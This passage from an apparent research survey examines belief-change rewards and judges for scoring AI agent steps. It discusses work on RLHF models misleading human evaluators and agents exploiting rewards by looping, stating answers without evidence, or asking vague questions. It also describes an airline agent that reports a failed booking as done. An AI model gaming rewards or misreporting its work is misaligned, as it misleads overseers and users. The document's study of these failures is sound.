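### Testing beliefs without knowing the truth

A developer can't observe the right posterior, so they can't check directly whether a model has reached it. A weaker test, which doesn't need the correct answers, is whether the model's changes in belief are predictable. A rational agent doesn't expect its confidence in a claim to rise or fall, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident now. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

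Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a simple consequence for agents that update by Bayes' rule: on average, the amount by which their beliefs move must equal the amount by which their uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question with belief π, they measure movement by the squared change and uncertainty by π(1 − π). If the next belief is π′, then

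(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The product on the right averages zero because the agent already knows π and its expectation of π′ is π. This holds for any kind of evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper of the same title illustrates the rule with someone who watches two fair coins land one after the other. The person's belief that both will land heads starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4.

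The rule extends to any number of answers by adding up the terms, and it also holds when KL divergence measures movement and entropy measures uncertainty. Together with the derivation above, this means that all three measures agree on average for a perfectly rational model, no matter how much they differ on a single step.

Excess movement is more movement than the fall in uncertainty can account for, and it indicates that an agent keeps changing its mind without getting surer. Augenblick and Rabin trace it to two habits, overreacting to new evidence and neglecting what one knew before. Underreacting to new evidence and clinging to a first impression produce too little movement, although clinging has to be strong to show up in a long run of evidence.

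The debugging run looks bad by this standard. Its squared movement, summed over the three causes, is 0.84, while uncertainty fell by only 0.075. But a rational agent with the same starting beliefs could also have runs like this one. Under the simplest bound, a researcher can reject rationality at the 95% level only if total movement exceeds 12.8, so in practice the test needs many runs.

The test also misses errors that matter for scoring steps. An agent passes if it ignores a piece of evidence altogether, or if it updates correctly given a mistaken idea of where its evidence comes from. An agent that always treats one machine's log as another's could therefore pass and still be wrong about every bug. The expression above is zero when the belief starts at exactly 1/2, whatever happens next, so the test can't detect errors made from that point. Noise in reading the beliefs also looks like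 movement. Failing the test is still a reason to distrust movement as a score.

Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts of over three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. A later paper, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A score based on how far such beliefs move would overrate steps that found weak evidence and underrate those that found strong evidence.

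### How well models' beliefs meet these conditions

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to five frontier models planning experiments. In one task, the model looks for the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. Over ten rounds, it proposes a batch of experiments, sees the results and proposes another.

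The researchers estimated the models' beliefs in two ways. A judge, GPT-5-mini, read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability that each option belonged to the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from actions, by counting how often each option appeared in the proposed batch. Over 13,484 traces, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76. This agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent, because the judge could often see the final choices in the trace.

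To compare the beliefs with the truth, Akke and colleagues counted an option as good if the combinations containing it ranked in the top third on average. They report three measures:

- AUROC, the chance that a good option gets a higher belief than a bad one, was between about 0.59 and 0.63 for all five models. Guessing gives 0.5.
- The Brier score, the average squared gap between belief and outcome, was about 0.30. Zero is perfect.
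- The expected calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, was about 0.29.

A low AUROC is partly excusable because the models had seen only a small part of the possible combinations. Akke and colleagues read the other two figures as clear overconfidence. They could not determine whether the agents overstated their beliefs or the judge misread them, and they suspect both. Other judge models produced the same values, but this doesn't settle the question, since different judges may all read too much certainty into a trace.

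The judge's probabilities are for the single best combination, so they add up to 1 across the options, but a third of the options count as good. In three of the six datasets used for this analysis, the options for each choice are the 20 amino acids. An agent with no opinion would give each amino acid a probability of 0.05, and would get a Brier score of 0.30 and a calibration error of 0.28. The Brier score and calibration error are therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The AUROC depends more on the order of the beliefs than on their size, and it shows that the beliefs were only slightly better than chance at picking out good options.

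The martingale test gave a clearer result. Akke and colleagues measured whether the current belief in an option predicts the next change in that belief. For a rational agent, the slope of this relationship is zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall back, which is a sign of overreaction. Noise in the judge's readings can produce the same pattern, because if the judge reads a belief too high in one round, the next reading will probably be lower. In a simulation, a rational agent with noisy readings got a slope of −0.035. Using the previous round's reading to correct for the noise brought the slope to 0.002, and a similar correction worked for excess movement.

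After these corrections, every model still overreacted on every dataset, even when the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first set of results as in later rounds. The beliefs inferred from actions showed the same overreaction, so a misreading by the judge is less likely to be the whole explanation, though it is still possible. The correction removes only noise that is independent from round to round, so a judge that exaggerates every opinion would still make the agent appear to overreact. An agent that deliberately tries different options in each batch would also appear to overreact in its actions, even if it hadn't changed its mind.

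Earlier work cited by Akke and colleagues found the opposite fault, entrenchment, when models reasoned repeatedly about real events or academic papers without receiving new data. A debugging agent has strong expectations about code and keeps receiving noisy observations, so it is more like the chemistry agents than those models, but the result may not carry over.

The tests so far assume that a model's beliefs change because of evidence, but beliefs can also drift because the context gets longer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them hold a discussion or read documents, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Reading alone had smaller effects. After reading long texts, Grok 4 changed its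 position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

These questions are matters of opinion, so a change of position isn't necessarily an error, and a debate is supposed to change minds. The result about reading matters more for step scores. An agent that opens a long file may change its beliefs about the bug even if the file has nothing to do with it, and a score based on belief change would credit that step. A developer can estimate the size of this effect by inserting an irrelevant passage of the same length and measuring how much the agent's beliefs change.

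Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, by giving the model tools that imply a position and recording which it chose. Stated positions and behaviour often diverged. In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases and its behaviour in 40.0%. When a partner tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, it changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in 43.3%. Stated positions shifted early in a conversation, while behaviour kept shifting as it went on. A movement score based on stated confidence could therefore miss a change in what the agent does many steps later.

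### Persuading a judge

When a step is scored by the change in a judge's belief, a high score means that the step persuaded the judge. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have long asked whether what persuades a judge also tends to be true, and two studies from 2024 seem to reach different conclusions.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train a model on human approval, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to decide whether the model's answer was correct. After training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems. Wen and colleagues report that the trained model's programs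 were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests while being partly wrong.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They repeated one of the experiments without the bugs and found no support for the original claims. In the forum version of their critique, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The original study's figures should not be used to estimate how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

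*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence on both sides. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a story it could not read. In a debate, two models that had the story argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
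|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the arguers more persuasive, for instance by having another model pick the most convincing of up to 16 candidate arguments (best-of-N selection). With language models as judges, accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, but the side defending the right answer gains more. A consultant has no opponent to point out what it leaves out, and the optimization helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer.

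If the consultant always persuades the judge, the judge is right exactly as often as the consultant, which here is half the time, and the judge's approval carries no information. An agent that explains its own steps to a judge is in the consultant's position. Nobody has told the agent to defend a wrong answer, so the harm will usually be smaller than in the experiment, but selecting its steps by how far they change the judge's belief applies the same pressure to persuade.

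Adding an opponent may not fix this. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without such a tool, they write, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge couldn't find out. In the debugging case, a second agent arguing for the expired password would help most if the judge could open the log and see which machine the log came from.

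## Using belief change as a reward for an agent's turns

A developer who trains an agent on questions with known answers can use truth-anchored gain as a reward without building a separate judge. The training data already contains the answer, and a language model can compute its probability for that answer in a single pass. Since 2025, several research groups have trained agents on belief changes, giving each turn (an action with its observation) its own reward. The methods differ in whose belief they measure and in whether the formula uses the known answer. These choices determine which useless or mistaken turns can earn a reward.

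### How little outcomes alone teach

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm in which the policy attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. If run i ends with outcome reward Rᵢ, every turn in that run gets the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes every turn in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Useless turns in a successful run therefore get credit too, and this credit averages out only over many runs.

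If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and there is no credit to share out. An agent that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all of five attempts 77% of the time. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, all five attempts in a group had the same outcome in 31% of groups on a collaborative programming benchmark, 38% on a set of conversational tasks, and 76% on τ²-Bench, whose customer-service tasks can take fifty turns.

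Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, describes a run that never recovered from this. The agent read documents to answer questions and received −2 for any output in the wrong format. GRPO at first raised its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.252 to 0.430. Format errors then spread until every attempt in every group scored −2, so the advantages all became zero and learning stopped. Dou used groups of two, where ties are far more likely than in larger groups, and says this may partly explain the failure.

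A separate reward for each turn distinguishes turns within a run and can differ between runs that all fail. Replaying the run many times from each turn would also produce per-turn rewards, but a reward based on belief change needs only one or two extra passes through a model.

### Rewards that use the known answer

Wang, Dai and colleagues introduced Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) in 2025 for agents that search for information. Let y\* be the known answer and hₜ everything in the run up to and including turn t. As Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, set out the method, each turn before the last earns

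rₜ = π(y\* | hₜ) − π(y\* | hₜ₋₁),

where π is the policy's probability for the answer, averaged over its tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. A search that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.3. The final turn earns the outcome reward. The algorithm normalises all the rewards in a group together and credits each turn with its own reward plus a discounted sum of the later ones.

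Chen and colleagues object to comparing all turns with one another. An agent's first search tends to bring the largest gain because the agent starts with nothing, so pooling the turns makes first searches look better than they are and later ones worse. Their method, A²TGPO, compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. It also rescales the sums so that early turns, which have more turns after them, do not get larger updates, and it lets turns with a high gain change the policy more in each update. They trained three models to use a search engine and tested them on questions that require facts from several documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

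| Model | GRPO | IGPO | A²TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.02 | 44.88 | 48.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.76 | 47.07 | 48.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.19 | 43.43 | 45.75 |

The IGPO figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, so they may understate IGPO's performance. Still, both methods use the same belief signal, and one gained almost nothing over outcome-only training while the other gained at least two points. A good part of the benefit therefore depends on how the algorithm processes the signal.

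Dou's method, CIGPO, measures the belief of a frozen model:

rₜ = log p(y\* | q, e₁, …, eₜ) − log p(y\* | q, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁),

where q is the question and e₁ to eₜ are the documents read so far. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more documents, the 3-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 0.518, compared with 0.430 for GRPO at its best. At step 50, when GRPO reached that best score, the two methods were level. CIGPO finished ahead because it went on learning after GRPO had collapsed. Dou suggests that any reward that varied between attempts might have prevented the collapse, and did not test belief change against a simpler one. With a single training run per method, the result is weak evidence that belief change in particular helps.

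The ΔBelief reward has produced larger gains. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play Twenty Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word and a larger model answers them. Let bₜ be the probability that the policy gives to the secret word after turn t. The reward is

rₜ = outcome + λ max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) − penalties,

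where λ sets the weight of the belief term and the penalties are for long games, repeated questions and invalid output. On words the models had not seen in training, the success rate was 24.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 33.7% for the 4-billion one. StarPO, an outcome-only method based on GRPO, reached 16.5% and 24.4%. The gains carried over to other games, and in a murder mystery where the agent questions an oracle, the lead over StarPO was 24.5 points for the smaller model and 28.5 for the larger. The weight needed care, since training worked best with λ at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 and above.

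### Going back and forth for reward

The max in the ΔBelief formula clips the belief term at zero, so the formula rewards rises in the agent's belief in the truth but doesn't penalize falls. Suppose this belief goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3, and up to 0.6 again. Summing the plain differences gives 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3, the net gain. Counting the fall as zero gives 0.6, and each further drop to 0.3 and return to 0.6 adds another 0.3.

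Ng, Harada and Russell published the general rule in 1999. Let Φ(s) be any measure of how promising a situation s is. For each move from s to s′, the developer adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), the values in between cancel, as they do for progress scores, which leaves only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of addition, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is best, provided that Φ is zero at the end of every run. They also recount an experiment that broke the rule. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned a reward for moving closer and lost nothing for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

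The agent's belief in the right answer can serve as Φ. The methods above don't reset Φ to zero at the end of a run, so even when each turn's reward is just the change in Φ, the agent earns extra reward for finishing with a high belief in the right answer. This is close to what the developer wants, but the agent still earns the extra reward if it becomes sure of the answer and doesn't give it.

Normalisation can also stop a rise and an equal fall from cancelling. A²TGPO divides each gain by the spread of gains at that turn. If the spread is 0.1 at turn 2 and 0.3 at turn 3, a rise of 0.3 at turn 2 counts as 3 and an equal fall at turn 3 counts as −1, ignoring the group means that the algorithm also subtracts. This example follows from the formula, not from an observed loop.

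Auzina and colleagues used clipping to avoid penalising temporary losses of confidence, which a good question can cause if its answer is misleading at first. They also used it because training went worse without it. The logarithmic changes ranged from about −22 to 24, and large negative values could outweigh the outcome reward.

The reported training curves show no sign of loops. The number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions both fell faster than under StarPO. These measures would reveal an agent that keeps repeating a question, but not one that moves its belief back and forth with differently worded questions.

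Several features of the game discourage loops. The agent loses 1 point for repeating a question and 0.05 for each turn, and the game ends after twenty turns or when the agent names the word. With λ at 0.1, a loop that halves the belief and then doubles it earns 0.07, but the two extra turns lose the agent 0.10. However, a loop in which the belief falls and recovers by ten logarithmic units would earn 1.0, half the reward for winning, so the per-turn penalty would not deter every loop.

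The algorithm's credit assignment probably protects more. Each turn's advantage depends only on the final outcome and the belief change in that turn. A turn that lowers the belief gets no credit for a later recovery, so training does not reinforce lowering the belief in order to raise it again. Combining clipped gains with IGPO's sum over later turns would remove this protection, because the turn that caused the fall would get credit for the recovery.

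### Rewards that leave the answer out

InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, is for agents that help users with vague requests, where there may be no single answer to measure belief in. It measures how much an observation changes what the agent does next:

rₜ = (1/L) Σ [log π(yₖ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ, y₁…yₖ₋₁) − log π(yₖ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ, ∅, y₁…yₖ₋₁)].

Here aₜ is the action, oₜ is the resulting observation, and y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the agent's next action. The symbol ∅ is the sentence "No information found", which replaces the observation in the second term. If an agent asks a customer which airport they want, hears "Leeds" and then searches for flights from Leeds, the question earns a high reward because the model would probably not have written "Leeds" without the reply.

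Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the observation and the next action, or how much one reveals about the other. The proof compares the agent's behaviour with its average behaviour over all possible observations, and a model that reads "No information found" may behave quite differently from that average. A second theorem gives the minimum information an agent needs. For example, it must collect at least 2.25 bits to identify one of eight equally likely intentions with 90% reliability. Information is therefore necessary for success but not sufficient, since an agent can collect any number of bits about something irrelevant.

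The InfoPO experiments show the same limit. Averaged over thirteen scores from three benchmarks, InfoPO reached 0.455 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.481 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.410 and 0.416 for the best rival training method. Training on the information reward alone, without the task reward, gave averages of 0.312 and 0.319. The untrained models had scored 0.267 and 0.326, so the information reward alone improved Qwen2.5-7B but not Qwen3-4B.

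In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) reward changes in an exact posterior, meaning the correct probabilities given all the evidence so far. Their main test is the Clue Selector Game, in which the agent has to find a secret number, between 1 and 100 in training, by asking about its properties. A program keeps the set C of numbers that fit all the replies, and a question earns mainly the share of candidates that it eliminates:

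rₜ = (|Cₜ| − |Cₜ₊₁|) / |Cₜ|.

The reward depends on the secret number only through the replies, since the number does not appear in this formula. If n candidates are equally likely, the right one has probability 1/n, and cutting the list to m raises its log probability by log(n/m). So from any given position, the questions that eliminate the most candidates also have the highest truth-anchored gain. This match depends on truthful replies, because one false reply can remove the secret number from the list, and the agent would still earn a reward for eliminating it.

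A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO found the number in 45.3% of games, compared with 14.7% for GRPO and 8.0% for the untrained model. The GRPO version received the same rewards, but they were added up over the game and credited equally to every turn. The comparison is therefore unusually well-controlled evidence for giving each turn its own credit, though the game is very small and simple. In a second test, a building game called CRAFT, the main reward was progress on the structure, so the result provides little evidence about rewarding belief change.

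When each turn's reward is the share of remaining candidates it eliminates, the total depends on how the agent narrows the list, because these shares don't cancel when summed the way differences do. An agent that eliminates candidates one at a time from a list of 100 earns 1/100, then 1/99, and so on, totaling 4.19 over 99 questions. One that halves the list each time finishes in seven questions and earns about 3.4. This doesn't matter in ECHO because the games are short and each turn is credited separately, but a developer who added up the rewards over a long run would be rewarding slow questioning. The logarithmic gain, log(|Cₜ| / |Cₜ₊₁|), gives both agents the same total.

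### Bad turns that would earn a reward

A turn can raise an agent's belief in the answer without providing support for it. The table applies each formula to three such cases. The entries are deduced from the formulas and exclude the outcome rewards used alongside them.

| Reward | States the right answer without evidence | Finds a shortcut | Meets a surprising but irrelevant observation |
|---|---|---|---|
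| IGPO, A²TGPO | Earns | Earns | Earns only if belief in the answer happens to rise |
| CIGPO | Does not earn | Earns | Earns only if belief in the answer happens to rise |
| ΔBelief | Earns | Earns | As for IGPO, but a fall costs nothing |
| InfoPO | Does not earn | Earns if it changes the next action | Earns if the agent reacts to it |
| ECHO | Does not earn | Earns if it eliminates candidates | Does not earn |

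The first column depends on what the model reads before it computes the probability. In IGPO and ΔBelief, the history includes the agent's own words. If the agent writes "this is probably Paris" and the answer is Paris, the probability of Paris goes up, whether or not any document supports it. A wrong guess usually lowers the probability of the correct answer, which discourages wild guessing, but an agent that often remembers the answer can learn to state it early and skip the search. CIGPO's formula contains only the question and the documents, so the agent's claims have no effect. InfoPO's reward can fall when the agent commits to an answer, because the agent will then act much the same whatever it observes.

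In two games printed by Auzina and colleagues, the secret word is "honeycrisp", and both trained agents win with a question that names several apples. One question lists honeycrisp, McIntosh and cider apples. The model playing the other side accepts this as a correct guess, which shows how loosely a task can define "stating the answer". The loophole is in the outcome reward, but naming many candidates may also raise the belief reward, because a language model can predict a word more easily once it is in the text.

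Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because tying the reward to the correct answer does not show how the agent reached it. In CIGPO's runs, correct answers had an average total gain of 4.06, but wrong answers in the right format still averaged 2.10. Dou describes one agent that read the same document twice, never found the government post the question asked about, and answered "Actress". Its reading may well have made the right answer somewhat more likely without revealing it.

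*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of shortcut under outcome-only training. In telecom tasks where both the agent and a simulated customer could carry out repairs, the agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that required the agent's tools remained hard.

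A stricter formula can exclude shortcuts that the developer has thought of. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, use one to train a model that writes questions for a search agent to practise on. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, had rewarded questions for being difficult. When Qian and colleagues re-ran it, the question-writing model had produced more than 80% of its supposed multi-document questions without searching, and for most of them the answer was already in the passage it started from. Their reward is the positive part of

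g = ℓ(y\* | q, full evidence) − max over b of ℓ(y\* | q, b),

where ℓ is a frozen model's average log probability per token for the answer and b runs through the shortcuts: no documents, the starting passage alone, the result of a single search, and each passage on its own. In an invented case, ℓ is −3.0 with no documents, −0.3 with one of the passages and −0.2 with all of them. The gain over having no documents is 2.8, but g is only 0.1, because a single passage almost gives the answer away.

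Across five models, agents trained on the new questions scored 1.7 to 9.5 points higher than Dr. Zero's on multi-document tests. Part of the improvement may come from the chains of linked facts that Qian and colleagues supplied to the question-writing model. Their reward scores questions rather than an agent's turns, so these results are not yet evidence about step scores. Clipping at zero is harmless here because each question is scored once, so there is no sequence in which to go back and forth. To score turns, the formula would have to compare the agent's evidence with every shorter route to the answer, and it would still miss any route that nobody had listed.

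The third kind of bad turn is mainly a problem for InfoPO. If a customer mentions a death in the family, the agent's next message will probably be a condolence, which it would have been unlikely to write otherwise. The turn that drew the customer's reply therefore gets a high reward without helping with the booking. A mistake can also be rewarded. In the debugging case, the agent misread a log from the wrong machine and then restarted the service with more memory. InfoPO would have rewarded opening the log because it made that restart much more likely.

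Kong and colleagues tested whether the agent learns to ask vague questions that bring long replies. They used a gate that reduces the weight of the information reward whenever the attempts in a group differ in outcome. With the gate, 58.8% of the turns in the top 10% by information reward were specific questions about the task, and 12.4% were generic open ones. Without it, the agent did learn to exploit the reward. Generic questions became much more frequent, and both the conversations and the agent's messages grew longer.

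### Agents that stop looking for information

These weaknesses don't make outcome-only training safer, because it can teach an agent to do without information, as Zou and colleagues found. In MediQ, one of their tasks, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis. The agent's success rate rose during training, but it did not learn to ask more informative questions.

To test how much the agent relied on the patient's answers, Zou and colleagues replaced them all with "Unknown". This lowered the success rate from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, but only from 61.00% to 55.50% after training. The trained agent also kept its first judgement more often. It had become better at guessing from the opening description and relied less on the patient's answers.

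They call this self-locking and attribute it to two problems that keep the agent stuck. An agent that uses answers poorly gains nothing from good questions, so training does not reinforce them. An agent that asks poor questions gets few useful answers and has little chance to learn to use them. To test the first problem, they kept the questions and answers the same but had a stronger model or a fixed rule update the beliefs. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more closely with success.

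Their remedy marks individual turns as good or bad. One mark is for whether the action brought new evidence, and the other is for whether the agent's stated confidence in the right answer rose. Within each run, the good turns share a bonus of 1 and the bad turns share a penalty of 1. If confidence goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3 and up to 0.6 again, the two rises get +½ each and the fall gets −1, so the total is zero and further rises and falls add nothing. The table gives test scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

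| Task | Outcome only | With marks for new evidence | With both marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a user's preferences | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Medical diagnosis (MediQ) | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

The second mark is a crude form of truth-anchored gain that keeps only the sign. It raised the score a great deal on the preference task, less on two others, and not at all on easy troubleshooting. When Zou and colleagues made the marks random by flipping each one with a probability of one half, the preference score was still 30.3, compared with 18.3 without marks. Some of the improvement on that task must therefore come from chance differences between runs or from a side effect of the method.

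### What a known answer fixes, and where there is none

When the reward is tied to a known answer, an agent gets no reward for a step that moves it away from that answer, such as misreading the log in the debugging case. If the developer uses plain differences in belief and lets gains and losses cancel, an agent that changes its mind back and forth gets no net reward either. The agent still gets a reward for lucky steps and shortcuts.

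The answer is available only in training, and only for some tasks. Auzina and colleagues tested their signal by generating eight possible questions at each turn, simulating the replies, and keeping the question that most increased the belief in the secret word. Success rates rose clearly for all three models, but they point out that the method cannot work in a real game, where the agent does not know the word. A deployed agent can benefit from habits it learned with this reward, but the developer cannot compute the reward to choose the agent's next action.

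Many tasks have several good answers. A bug may have three acceptable fixes. If the reward measures belief in only one of them, an agent working towards another loses points for good work. Auzina and colleagues note that relying on a single reference answer may reduce the variety of what an agent produces. Other tasks, such as writing a research report or creating a new design, have no reference answer.

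If a developer replaces the known answer with the one a model currently favours, or with the majority answer over several attempts, the reward can again favour turns that move the agent towards a wrong answer. After misreading the log, the debugging agent gave 75% of its belief to a memory shortage. If the developer took that as the answer, the misreading would earn 0.91 bits and the sound test that followed would lose 2.91 bits.

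ECHO avoids this by listing every possibility and removing those the evidence excludes, which works for a hundred numbers but not for the possible causes of a failure in a large program. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that they have an exact posterior only because they built the game to provide one. Zou and colleagues' first mark, for new evidence, doesn't need an answer, and used alone, it improved results on every task in the table. But in open-ended work, someone has to decide whether a finding is new and relevant, and if the developer leaves that decision to a model, the reward depends on a judge again.

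## Building the judge and testing it against ground truth

When there is no known answer to base a reward on, the developer has to build a judge and find out how often it is wrong. The judge's verdicts depend on the model, the rubric, and which parts of the run the developer includes in the input.

### How much of the run to show

He and colleagues had GPT-5.5 pick the step to blame in 70 of their file-finding runs, using two views of each run. In the full view, the judge read the whole run and its outcome. In the short view, it read only the first 60% of the run, without the outcome. The model and rubric were the same in both.

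The average position of the blamed step, on a scale from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at its end, was 0.214 in the short view and 0.751 in the full view, a shift of 0.537. The blamed step was later in the full view in 59 runs, the same in ten and earlier in one. The researchers repeated the comparison on 23 of the runs with two Qwen models. The shift was 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and 0.43 and 0.39 for the Qwen models.

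Part of this shift comes from the design, because a judge that sees only the first 60% of a run can't pick a step from the rest. A judge that picked steps at random would pick an average position of 0.3 in the short view and 0.5 in the full view, a shift of 0.2. One that always picked the last step it could see would shift by 0.4. The observed shift is larger than both, so having more steps to choose from doesn't fully explain it.

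The later choice may still have been right. If the step that caused the failure usually came after the first 60%, the short-view judge had to name an earlier step that wasn't responsible, and the full-view judge was right to choose a later one. The replays could not settle this because they did not identify a decisive step in any run. The short view also hid both the later steps and the outcome, and either omission could have caused the shift. A better experiment would let both judges choose only among the steps in the first 60%.

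In 90% of runs, GPT-5.5's full-view choice was a step that opened or revealed a file that the reference solution changes, although only 41% of all steps did so. Among those steps, it favoured the later ones. A rule that uses no model, picking the last such step, chose the same step as the judge in 24% of runs, compared with 5% for a random pick. One of the two Qwen judges showed no clear preference for such steps, so this preference is less general than the shift itself.

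### Why hindsight distorts a verdict, and when to allow it

Later events carry information about the task as well as about the step. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent skips a check at random in half of its runs. On easy tasks it succeeds every time with the check and 90% of the time without it. On hard tasks it succeeds 60% of the time with the check and 10% without it. Skipping the check therefore lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points on average.

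Among the successful runs, 90% of those without the check were on easy tasks, compared with 63% of those with it. Successful runs that skipped the check therefore tend to go smoothly afterward, and a judge that is shown how they continued may rate the check as unnecessary. Statisticians call the outcome a collider because both the step and the difficulty of the task affect it. Looking only at runs with a given outcome creates a link between step and difficulty that doesn't exist across all runs.

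Later steps can also mislead in a simpler way. If a careless edit causes a crash and the agent then repairs it, the repair looks like the step that saved the run, even though it was only needed because of the edit.

A developer debugging a failed run needs hindsight, such as the error message that appeared ten steps after the bad edit. Hindsight also helps to check the claims an agent makes in a step. When the agent in the debugging case concluded that the service had run out of memory, only the later test showed that the claim was probably false. But the test's result doesn't affect whether running the test was sensible.

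A developer can therefore score each step twice. A judge with the short view, cut off just after the step, decides whether the action was reasonable, and a judge with the full view checks the claims. Fan and colleagues instead told a single judge to ignore hindsight, which is cheaper. The results of He and colleagues are a reason to check whether that instruction works, by comparing a few hundred of the single judge's labels with labels from the short view.

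A judge used to steer a search has to score each step before the later steps exist. The test should therefore hide the later steps, so that the judge doesn't have information it would lack in use.

### The agent's own account

Most of the text in a run may come from the agent, which states its plans, interprets what it finds and reports the result. Research published in January 2026 found that judges approve more runs when someone rewrites the agent's reasoning and leaves its actions unchanged.

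Quinn and colleagues report a case in which an agent's account contradicted the record. An airline agent tried to book a flight, and the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. A judge with a generic rubric passed the run and scored it and two similar runs between 0.85 and 0.90. Whenever a tool returned an error, the message was in the judge's input, so showing the judge the evidence was not enough.

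Removing the agent's words from the input would solve this problem, but a judge that reads only tool calls and results can't detect that the agent misread a log, because the misreading is in the reasoning. It is better to keep the agent's statements, label them as claims, and require the judge to cite an observation for every claim it accepts. The developer can measure how much the agent's account affects the verdicts by scoring the same runs with and without its reasoning and final message, then checking the verdicts that differ against ground truth.

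### Edits that should change a score, and edits that should not

Comparing scores before and after a controlled edit shows what a judge responds to. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this with two open process reward models for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. They had GPT-4o edit the solutions in ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the edits change only the wording or order, so the score should stay the same. The other four break the link between the question and the solution, or insert a false assumption.

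The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers scored each solution by its lowest step score. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success, so they used the last step's score. The table gives the average change.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
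| Replace the question with another one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

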